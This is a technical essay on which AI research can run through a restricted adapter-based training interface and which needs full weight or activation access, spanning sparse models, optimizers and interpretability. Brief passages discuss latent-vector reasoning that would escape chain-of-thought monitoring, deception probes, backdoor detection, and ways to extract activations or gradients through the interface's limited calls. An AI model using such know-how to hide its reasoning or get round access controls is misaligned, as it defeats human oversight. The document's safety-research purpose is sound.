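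An architecture experiment usually needs pretraining, often at several sizes, which an adapter-based interface can't provide. A provider could let callers pretrain models from a fixed menu of architectures, but someone with a new idea would still have to write the code for it. The experiment doesn't need protected weights, since training a new 3-billion-parameter model doesn't expose the weights of the provider's best model. The main exception is a retrofit, such as giving an expensive existing model more efficient attention and training it a little further.

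### Models with mostly zero weights

Some architecture research aims to make models easier to understand. In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every optimizer step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

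The models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, the team removed as much of the model as it could while keeping performance at a set level. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

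The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit comes from a task about closing nested lists. They found that the model estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

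Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to reach the frontier. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

An adapter can't produce a model whose weights are mostly zero. The adapter adds a low-rank matrix BA to the base weights W, and a low-rank matrix generally can't cancel nearly all of W. The researcher also has to delete weights after each update, and `optim_step` has no setting for this. But the basic research needs only small, newly trained models.

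Researchers may also want to use a sparse model to explain an existing model. Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest doing this for a frontier model on a narrow subject such as deception. This would require reading and replacing the frontier model's activations, which the interface does not allow.

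### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps as text before they answer, and people or other models can check that text for signs of bad intentions. An architecture that let a model reason without producing text would remove this check.

Developers might want such an architecture anyway because a model could carry far more information forward if it passed a vector to its next step without first reducing it to a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. But a monitor would see only numbers. Researchers at Meta tried passing vectors this way in 2024 with a method called Coconut, which they applied to the small language model GPT-2. It feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input.

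Passing vectors between steps instead of tokens doesn't require any weight matrix to change shape, unlike the other examples. An adapter could in principle learn to use the vectors, but the server's procedure prevents it. `sample` turns every step into a token, and `forward_backward` takes a list of tokens, so the caller can't send a vector or tell the server to reuse one. Training would also have to carry gradients back through the earlier vectors. Designs that repeat some layers many times before each token depart further from a standard transformer and usually need pretraining.

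With the existing calls, a researcher could reward a model for very short reasoning and study what happens when its text becomes hard to read. That would imitate only part of the problem, because the provider could still log every token, and it wouldn't test whether a monitor can learn to decode hidden vectors. Small models are enough to develop the decoding methods, but the most important tests would probably need a capable model, since a weak model's reasoning may contain little worth hiding. Leaving out a call for hidden reasoning also improves security, because an AI agent that can only use the interface can't switch a protected model to reasoning that nobody can read.

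### The design as a secret

A company that hides its weights may also want to hide its architecture. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research post on Tinker, notes that researchers at AI companies can normally see how the models they work on are built, and that an interface would make the architecture much harder to learn. An interface can't hide the architecture from the people who design it, because they can't improve a design without knowing it.

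A design is also much easier to steal than weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size. But the central idea of *mHC* fits in a few equations that a person could memorise. A downloaded adapter would probably reveal the number of layers and the size of the matrices, because the archive that Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* describes contains a separate A and B for every adapted matrix.

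### How much progress has come from architecture

Shlegeris is unsure how much this secret matters. He suspects that architecture changes have been a minority of algorithmic improvement since the invention of the transformer. We can check this roughly against published estimates, which measure an improvement by how much computation it saves, so a method that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as a gain of 2. Because gains multiply, we calculate shares of progress using logarithms, so a gain of 4 counts as twice as much progress as a gain of 2.

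Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold up to 2023. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That was an architecture change, but Shlegeris's claim concerns what came after it. The remaining gain is a factor of about 9.6. Of this, a factor of 3.7 came from a better balance between model size and training data, which isn't architecture. Most of the other factor of 2.6 came from architecture. Mixture-of-experts models contributed a factor of 2, according to estimates from earlier studies, and newer versions of four components contributed a factor of 1.33. One of the four was a training schedule, which isn't architecture but made little difference.

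For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave 3.7. The recipes also include new optimizers and training settings, so architecture's share is lower than the figure in the last row below.

| Estimate | Architecture | Everything else | Architecture's share |
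|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, after the transformer | 2.6 | 3.7 | 42% |
| The same, with their upper estimate of 3 for better data | 2.6 | 11.1 | 28% |
| The same as the first row, with 2.7 for the newer components | 5.4 | 3.7 | 56% |
| Patel and Han | 3.7, including optimizers | 12.0 | 34% |

The evidence mostly supports Shlegeris, but less firmly than it might appear from the table. The third row uses a figure that Gundlach and colleagues got by comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. That figure alone is enough to make architecture the majority until data is counted. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the totals rely on extrapolation.

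Both studies also measure only how efficiently a model learns in pretraining, so they leave out savings in running a model, which were the main purpose of V4's new attention. Patel and Han add that much of the value of model research lies in making very large training runs possible at all. Xie and colleagues' work on stability is a good example. A competitor might therefore gain more from a stolen architecture than these shares imply.

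Some gains also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that many past improvements also grew with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few of them, together with better data, may explain much of the measured progress. A promising architecture can therefore look unremarkable in a small proxy model, so a company may have to test it in a much larger run. That run starts from random weights, but if the design works, it produces weights that the company will want to protect.

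## New optimizers

DeepSeek trained its V4 models with Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most developers had used Adam for years. A better optimizer reaches the same loss with less computation. Someone using a training interface can tune Adam, and can even make it behave like several older optimizers, but can't run Muon on a model's full weight matrices because the server never calculates their gradients.

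### Adam's six settings

Apart from weight decay, Adam moves each parameter by −η · m / (√v + ε), where m and v are the bias-corrected running averages of its gradient g and of g². Dividing by √v makes the step almost independent of the gradient's size. On the first step, m is g and √v is |g|, so a parameter with a gradient of 2 and a parameter with a gradient of 0.002 both move by the learning rate η. On later steps, a parameter whose gradients keep the same sign still moves by about η, while one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves.

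The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how far back the two averages reach, roughly 1/(1 − β) steps. Tinkex, a third-party client for Tinker, gives defaults of 0.9 and 0.95, or about 10 and 20 steps. Its defaults come with a warning not to expect the more familiar β₂ of 0.999, which would average over about 1,000 steps. The constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻¹².

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. If it shrank the gradient by the same factor at every step, Adam's update would barely change, because the factor would appear in both m and √v and nearly cancel. Clipping therefore matters when it shrinks a few unusually large gradients and leaves the others unchanged.

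Weight decay, λ, has a different effect on an adapter than in full fine-tuning because the base weights W are frozen. It pulls A and B towards zero, which moves the model back towards its original behaviour. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (Anson, Houghton and Milsom, 2026) points out that decaying A and B separately multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)², so BA shrinks about twice as fast as a full matrix would. A caller who wants the ordinary rate can halve λ.

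### What the settings can imitate

If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost constant and Adam stops adjusting its steps to the size of the gradients. It then becomes gradient descent with momentum, where each step follows an average of recent gradients. For example, if typical gradients are around 0.0001 and the caller sets ε to 1 and η to 0.01, the denominator varies by about 0.01% and each parameter moves by 0.01 times its averaged gradient.

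At the other extreme, setting both decay rates to zero removes the averaging. Then m = g and √v = |g|, so with a small ε each parameter moves by η against the sign of its gradient. The caller sends new settings with every `optim_step`, so changing them between steps allows a few more update rules.

| Settings | Change to each number | Equivalent optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| ε far larger than √v | −(η/ε) · m | Gradient descent with momentum |
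| The same, with β₁ = 0 | −(η/ε) · g | Plain gradient descent |
| β₁ = β₂ = 0, small ε | −η · sign(g) | Sign descent |
| β₁ = 0, small ε | −η · g / √v | RMSprop |
| β₁ = 0, β₂ almost 1, small ε, η falling as 1/√(step number) | −η₀ · g / √(sum of all past g²) | Adagrad |

In the last row, η₀ is the starting learning rate. These equivalences follow from the formula and are not documented features. Thinking Machines lists the six settings without permitted ranges, so the server may reject extreme values or lose precision on them.

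Callers also can't run some close relatives of these optimizers, such as one that updates each parameter using only the sign of its averaged gradient. Setting Adam's β₂ to zero and keeping β₁ above zero doesn't do this, because Adam then divides the average m by the size of the latest gradient, which produces a huge step whenever that gradient is near zero.

The imitation also applies only to the adapter matrices A and B. Plain gradient descent on A and B doesn't change the full weight matrix by −ηG, the update it would make in full fine-tuning.

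### What the adapter's gradients leave out

To see which information the server discards, consider one layer that multiplies an input x by W' = W + BA. In the backward pass, the server calculates for each token a vector d, which describes how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. The full gradient is the sum over tokens

G = Σ d xᵀ

Small changes dB and dA to the adapter change W' by dB·A + B·dA. Multiplying that by G entry by entry and adding up gives the change in the loss. Rearranging the sum gives the adapter's two gradients, the first for B and the second for A:

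GAᵀ = Σ d (Ax)ᵀ

BᵀG = Σ (Bᵀd) xᵀ

The server needs only the short vectors Ax and Bᵀd, so it never forms G.

Anything in G that A and B both miss therefore disappears. Anson and colleagues write the surviving part as

H = G − (I − P_B) G (I − P_A)

where P_B keeps the output directions that B covers, P_A keeps the input directions that A covers, and I is the matrix that changes nothing. At rank 32, the discarded term covers 4,064 of 4,096 directions on each side, or 98.4% of the possible changes to the matrix. The loss of information may be smaller than that, since real gradients often concentrate in a few directions. But two gradients that differ only in the discarded term look identical to the adapter, so no choice of Adam settings can tell them apart.

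A caller might reconstruct the gradient G once. A new adapter has B = 0, so one step of imitated gradient descent makes B proportional to GAᵀ. The caller could take this step on the same batch with 128 different random A matrices and download all the adapters, which together would cover all 4,096 input directions. Even then, the caller could not apply a full-rank update or calculate the next gradient at the new weights.

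### Muon

Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit, whereas Adam treats it as a collection of separate numbers. Muon keeps a running total M of the gradient matrix and splits it by singular value decomposition:

M ← μM + G

M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − η · UVᵀ

The constant μ, usually 0.95, determines how quickly the influence of old gradients decays. The columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and Σ holds the strengths. Leaving out Σ sets every strength to 1, which is called orthogonalizing the matrix. The weights then move equally far along every direction, including those that would otherwise get much smaller updates because a few patterns dominate the gradient.

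Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales M down and repeats a polynomial five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This keeps the directions unchanged and brings every strength to roughly 1. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Muon suits the large matrices inside a network. The PyTorch library now includes it, and PyTorch's example code uses AdamW for all other parameters.

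Applying Muon to A and B separately gives a different result, as a 2 × 2 example shows. Take the gradient

G = [4 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its strengths are 4 and 1, so Muon replaces it with [1 0; 0 1] and moves W by −η times that. Now take a rank-1 adapter with B = [1; 1] and A = [1 1]. Its gradients are GAᵀ = [4; 1] and BᵀG = [4 1]. Orthogonalizing a single row or column only scales it to length 1, which gives [0.97; 0.24] and [0.97 0.24]. For small η, W' then moves by −η times

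[0.97; 0.24][1 1] + [1; 1][0.97 0.24] = [1.94 1.21; 1.21 0.49]

The strengths of this matrix are 2.63 and 0.20. Muon should have made them equal, but the larger is now 13 times the smaller, a bigger ratio than in the original gradient. No other small change to this A and B would give the matrix Muon should produce, because any such change gives a matrix whose two diagonal entries have the same sum as its other two entries, and in Muon's matrix those sums are 2 and 0.

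*LoRA meets Riemannion* (2025) explains that the result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to split BA into B and A. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA, and therefore the model, unchanged, but in the example it changes the update to [2.43 0.97; 2.06 0.61].

Rank is a further obstacle in a real model. One training step on a rank-32 adapter changes the weight matrix by an update of rank 64 at most, while Anson and colleagues note that Muon's update usually has full rank, which would be 4,096 here.

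### Muon at larger scale

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the Muon optimizer with AdamW at the AI company Moonshot AI. They trained five models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimizer, on 9 to 39 billion tokens. They searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so the comparison probably didn't favour Muon. Muon needed about 52% of the computation AdamW did to reach the same loss.

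They also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 37.2 against the AdamW model's 29.3 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 19.8 against 16.1 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The two scored almost the same on the exam questions of MMLU, and the AdamW model scored higher on the BBH reasoning tasks, 45.3 against 43.2.

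Muon needed two changes before it worked at this size. One was weight decay, which the original version lacked. Without it, Muon's advantage shrank as the team trained larger models on more tokens. The weights and layer outputs had grown too large for the 16-bit numbers used in training to represent precisely. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual number for that size, Muon learned faster at first without decay, but the version with decay finished ahead of both that version and AdamW.

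The other change corrected the size of the updates. Each row of an orthogonalized n × n matrix has length 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√n. That is 1/16 in a model of width 256 and 1/64 in a model of width 4,096, so the same learning rate moves the larger model's weights a quarter as far. Liu and colleagues multiply each update by the square root of the matrix's longer side, and then by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses 0.18 instead of 0.2.

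Kimi K2, a later and much larger Moonshot model, also needed a step that rescales the query and key matrices to cap attention scores and prevent sudden jumps in the loss (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

Later comparisons mostly support Muon in pretraining. *Muon* (2025), a smaller comparison, found that the optimizer needed 48 to 52% as much computation as AdamW, with slightly larger savings in bigger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving at larger ones, while AdamW did not. AdamW still worked better for one type of weight in Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reports that Microsoft used Muon to train MAI-Base-2, a model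 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The overhead of Muon's extra arithmetic is less settled. Liu and colleagues put the optimizer's time at 1 to 3% of the time for the forward and backward passes, but according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, the overhead grows rapidly with model size.

A lower pretraining loss may not produce a better finished model, though. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW models beat Muon models after fine-tuning once the pretraining data was large enough. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. The researchers attribute the reversal to the margin between the model's score for the correct token and its scores for the others, relative to the spread of those other scores. With little pretraining data, Muon models have the larger margin, but with more data AdamW models do, which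 may help them withstand fine-tuning.

### Testing optimizers on small models

An optimizer experiment requires access to all of a model's gradients and permission to change all its weights, but the model can be newly trained and contain no secrets. For this reason, Redwood Research lists new optimizers as work for small models. Researchers still have to determine how small the model can be before the results become misleading.

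In the most detailed study, Xin re-tested a variant of Muon from *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. Xin trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters on a single inexpensive GPU. With the same settings for both methods, the variant used a third less computation than ordinary weight decay at the smallest size. After Xin tuned each method separately, the saving fell to about 3%. Most of the apparent gain came from a shared setting that suited ordinary weight decay badly.

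The small remaining advantage held for all four random seeds at the smallest size, and it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte of text at the largest. The best settings also changed with size, and extrapolating from the two smaller sizes made the decay 1.3 to 1.5 times too strong at the third. That worsened results by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, enough to distort the comparison. The trend is tentative because the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting and some of the best settings lay outside the range that Xin tried.

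A small test can therefore make a useless optimizer look good if the researcher neglects the baseline, or hide an improvement that grows with size. It can also miss a failure that appears only in a longer run, as happened when Muon was used without weight decay.

Even so, the weight-decay and update-size problems appeared at 800 million parameters, far below the frontier. Researchers could have found and fixed both without access to a protected model, which supports Redwood's classification. The attention problem in Kimi K2 is a better argument for testing at full scale, as is the reversal after fine-tuning, which a company can't see without pretraining on a realistic amount of data. A test at that scale is a frontier training run, and its weights need protection as they improve. The optimizer's designer doesn't need to have the weights, but someone has to install the code on the servers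 that hold them, unless the provider has already added the optimizer to a menu of approved ones.

### Optimizer experiments that still fit

Adapter-based interfaces easily support learning-rate and weight-decay schedules, because each `optim_step` call takes its own learning rate and weight decay. The weight-decay schedule that Xin tested shrinks weights by λη²/η_max at each step, where η is the current learning rate and η_max is the highest in the run. A caller can reproduce this on an adapter by setting the decay to λη/η_max at each step. But the results would show how to regularize an adapter, not how to control weight growth in pretraining.

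Users can also study the effect of resetting an optimizer's state. Thinking Machines documents one call that reloads an adapter with Adam's running averages and another that reloads it without them.

The caller also controls batch size, since gradients accumulate until the next `optim_step`. But adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, where *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found Muon's advantage over AdamW to be greatest. An adapter experiment would therefore be a poor test of that finding.

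An adapter-based interface would be an equally poor way to study the effects of pretraining a model with one optimizer and fine-tuning it with another. Liu and colleagues found that switching can hurt performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with Muon throughout scored 68.0, one trained with AdamW throughout scored 64.6, and one pretrained with AdamW and fine-tuned with Muon scored 62.1. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that Muon was instead the better fine-tuning optimizer for AdamW-pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, but that its advantage almost vanished with eight times as much pretraining data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds that adapters reduce the mismatch because they limit how far the weights can move. That helps someone who plans to deploy an adapter, but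 it would hide the problem from someone who plans to fine-tune all the weights.

The remaining possibility is an optimizer designed for adapters, such as sMuon, which Anson and colleagues built. It orthogonalizes H, the part of the gradient that the adapter can express, and then finds the changes to the adapter's matrices, A and B, that come closest to the result. It needs only these matrices and their gradients. At rank 128 it took 20 milliseconds per step, compared with about 1,460 for the forward and backward passes, so a provider could offer it without adding much time to each step.

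The benefit depended on the model. On Moonlight, sMuon scored best or tied for best on 6 of 11 benchmarks, and AdamW did so on only 1. On Qwen2.5-3B, AdamW scored highest on HumanEval, with 54.9% against 51.8% for sMuon and 20.1% for Muon applied separately to A and B. Some of the spread may be noise, since the study selected one run per optimizer by validation loss.

A Tinker caller can't supply an optimizer like this, so Thinking Machines would have to offer it. One copy of the Tinker documentation describes `optim_step` as an Adam update only. Another copy from Thinking Machines, probably newer because it lists an extra argument, refers to "the optimizer selected at model creation".

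## Interpretability of activations and weights

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, usually by examining the numbers inside it. Small models are a weaker substitute here than in optimizer research, because explaining why a particular model behaves as it does requires examining that model. Redwood Research expects this work to need detailed access to frontier weights. But some interpretability methods use only outputs or a trained adapter, which a training interface already provides. Many use activations, and a smaller group uses the weight matrices themselves.

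### Studying the adapter

Log-probabilities and samples show what a model does, but very different internal procedures could produce the same outputs. A downloaded adapter is more informative because it contains everything that training changed. A rank-1 adapter is especially simple because, for each token and each matrix it adapts, it computes only one number, A·x, from the matrix's input x.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used these numbers as a measurement tool. They trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapter covered all seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers and produced 448 numbers per token. It had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model, or at most about 10 million. That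 is roughly one parameter per token of training text, close to the rule of thumb for supervised training.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

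On AIME's 30 problems, the adapter solved 15 and full fine-tuning 18.

Ward and colleagues interpreted each of the adapter's 448 numbers by having a language model describe what the 64 passages that activated it most had in common. The model classified 22% of the numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the base model. The adapter's numbers responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and phrases typical of reasoning. One consistently responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to recheck their work.

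When the researchers removed the adapter's attention parts, the model did worse but still beat the base model. Removing the feed-forward parts instead dropped it below the base model on one of the three benchmarks. The researchers also tried to control the model by amplifying single directions, but the results were inconclusive because a noticeable effect took more than 50 times the normal strength. The evidence connects the directions to reasoning text but doesn't show that any one of them causes reasoning.

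On a protected model, a Tinker user could train this adapter but couldn't repeat most of the analysis. Computing A·x requires the activation x, which the user can't read, so they would have 448 pairs of directions but no measurements. They also couldn't remove parts of the adapter, because no documented training call accepts an edited one. They could train one adapter on only the attention layers and another on only the feed-forward layers, but each would learn to make up for the missing part.

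Some methods use an adapter to test the model underneath it. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) looks for backdoors in image classifiers by training a small diagnostic adapter on each suspect model and examining the direction in which training moves it. Among 27 backdoored models, a rank-1 adapter identified the backdoor in 48%, a rank-8 adapter in 96% and a rank-64 adapter in all of them. This approach works with a training interface if the signal can be read from the adapter alone. Backdoors are much harder to find in language models, because the models are far larger and an attacker can choose almost any output.

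In principle, a caller could extract a few activations with the existing calls. The caller would put a new adapter on the unembedding, send a loss that counts only one token, and choose Adam settings that imitate plain gradient descent. The row of B for the target token would then change in proportion to Ax, where x is the model's final activation for that token, and the caller can work out the scaling factor from the log-probability. At rank 32, each adapter yields 32 numbers, so recovering one activation of 4,096 numbers takes 128 adapters, as many as reconstructing a full gradient. This would be far too slow for researchers, who often need millions of activations.

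### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A researcher might run a model on texts labelled honest or deceptive, save the residual-stream vector x from one layer for each text, and fit

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the text is deceptive. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe has only 4,097 parameters, so it costs almost nothing to run while the model generates text. It needs to read one layer and changes nothing.

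Steering changes the activations. The researcher usually runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracts the average activation on one set from the average on the other. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector v at the same layer,

x ← x + αv

can make the model more polite or more rude, depending on the sign of α. The method relies on the same addition having a similar effect in many contexts. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive structure of the residual stream doesn't guarantee this, although it seems to hold in some cases.

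A rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream adds B multiplied by A·x, which amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A caller can therefore train a steering effect into a model, but the interface doesn't let them derive a vector from activations or apply one of their choice.

Sparse autoencoders try to find out what an activation vector contains. A model seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

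f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and E and D are learned matrices. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of f active. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, called a feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it. When Ward and colleagues trained an autoencoder on their adapter's 448 numbers, 62% of the roughly 2,000 features had one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the original numbers.

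Autoencoders usually read one layer, but training them takes activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire made small changes to a fast inference server, the software that runs a model for many users, so that it also saved activations. The same setup let its researchers steer the model partway through its reasoning. The account is the company's own and mainly concerns infrastructure, but it shows that activation research is feasible on very large models. The work was possible only because Goodfire could run the model on its own servers.

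Demand for autoencoders may be less secure than that effort suggests. In March 2025, Neel Nanda posted an update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks and said it would make research on them a lower priority.

Autoencoders can also compare two models. Nanda describes a method that runs each prompt through a base model and its chat version, concatenates the two residual-stream vectors, and trains one autoencoder on them. Features can then belong to one model or to both. An autoencoder trained only on the base model may miss what fine-tuning added. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that such autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adapted models poorly, and that the adapters' directions were about 74 degrees from the base model's at every rank, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. A company that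 built one set of autoencoders for a protected model could therefore overlook the effects of its researchers' adapters. The paper proposes training a separate autoencoder for each adapter.

Features show what is present at a layer, but not how the model got from one layer's features to the next. Researchers use attribution graphs to estimate this. They train a transcoder for every feed-forward layer, which works like an autoencoder except that it predicts the layer's output from its input. They then run a prompt and estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature with respect to that activation. These contributions form a graph that leads from the prompt to the predicted token.

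This requires much more than one residual-stream vector per token. An 80-layer model has 80 feed-forward inputs and 80 outputs to save, and the researcher also needs gradients and attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. The last step of the graph also uses weights. An article in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* connects features to output tokens by following the path from the feature through the feed-forward output and the residual stream to the scores for each token, and that path includes the model's weight matrices.

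### Taking weight matrices apart

Transcoders replace part of a model with a different kind of network, which may compute its outputs differently from the original. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the alternative of looking for mechanisms in the model's weights, where training stores whatever the model has learned. Early methods for doing this were impractical because each component was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the components smaller by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

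Their method writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c works like a rank-1 adapter, with v_c as its input direction and u_c as its output direction. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has 2.4 million weights, while one piece of it has 3,840 numbers. The pieces and a remainder Δ sum exactly to the matrix, and a penalty keeps Δ small. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, because the model may fit more mechanisms into the matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

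A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. If g is 0, the model should be able to do without the piece. To test this, the method picks a multiplier m between g and 1 for every piece and builds new matrices

W' = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The method runs the model with these matrices and measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. Some multipliers are random, and others come from an adversarial optimization that searches for the multipliers that change the predictions most. Training then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to reduce this change, while penalties discourage the method from marking many pieces as important, or the same piece too often.

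The adversary is needed because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a simple test, even though removing only one would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needed 205. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its pretraining, so the decomposition still misses a good deal. The adversary could also break the model if it searched for long enough. The average divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

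One experiment uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost", and the researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that would keep this prediction. When they tested each set only by removing everything else, six pieces were enough, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Some of the six carried the information that a princess is female, and others encoded that "lost" often precedes a pronoun. But when the adversary chose which of the other pieces to remove, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Many of the 150 probably work by suppressing other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on small circuits in language models.

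Interventions on single pieces can also separate a model's knowledge that something is open from its knowledge of what kind of bracket it is. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two of the pieces lowered this to 0.046, and the model shifted to other closing symbols, such as ")".

### Circuits in products of matrices

Some mechanisms are visible only in the product of two matrices. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the attention score qᵢ · kⱼ, leaving out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, is

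(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ

The product W_QᵀW_K shows which kinds of token will attend to which, without running the model on any text. Decomposing the two matrices turns the product into a sum over pairs of one query component and one key component, which researchers can examine one pair at a time.

Attention layers run several heads in parallel, each with its own attention scores, and researchers have usually studied one head at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the most active query piece and key piece in the model's second layer interacted strongly when tokens were close together and weakly or negatively when they were far apart. Both pieces were important for nearly every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the scores had the same effect in every head that had attended to recent tokens. The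 mechanism was therefore spread across heads, including some that earlier methods would not have called "previous token heads".

### Why other access doesn't replace the weights

None of this would work with log-probabilities alone. Every training step of the decomposition runs the model with matrices that are altered differently for each token. For an average token, about 9,800 of the 10,000 active pieces (about 400 per matrix) are unimportant, and the method may scale down any of them. A rank-32 adapter can change a matrix in only 32 directions, which are the same for every token. The pieces must also add up to W, which a caller can't check without seeing W.

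Access to activations comes closer to replacing access to weights, but only by revealing the weights. If a caller could read the input x and the output Wx of a single matrix W for 768 linearly independent inputs, they could use linear algebra to recover a matrix with 768 columns exactly, so this access would be no safer than sharing the matrix. Residual-stream vectors reveal less because they show only the combined effect of a whole attention or feed-forward layer, which isn't linear. They also show only what happened on a given input, not what would have happened if part of a matrix had been removed.

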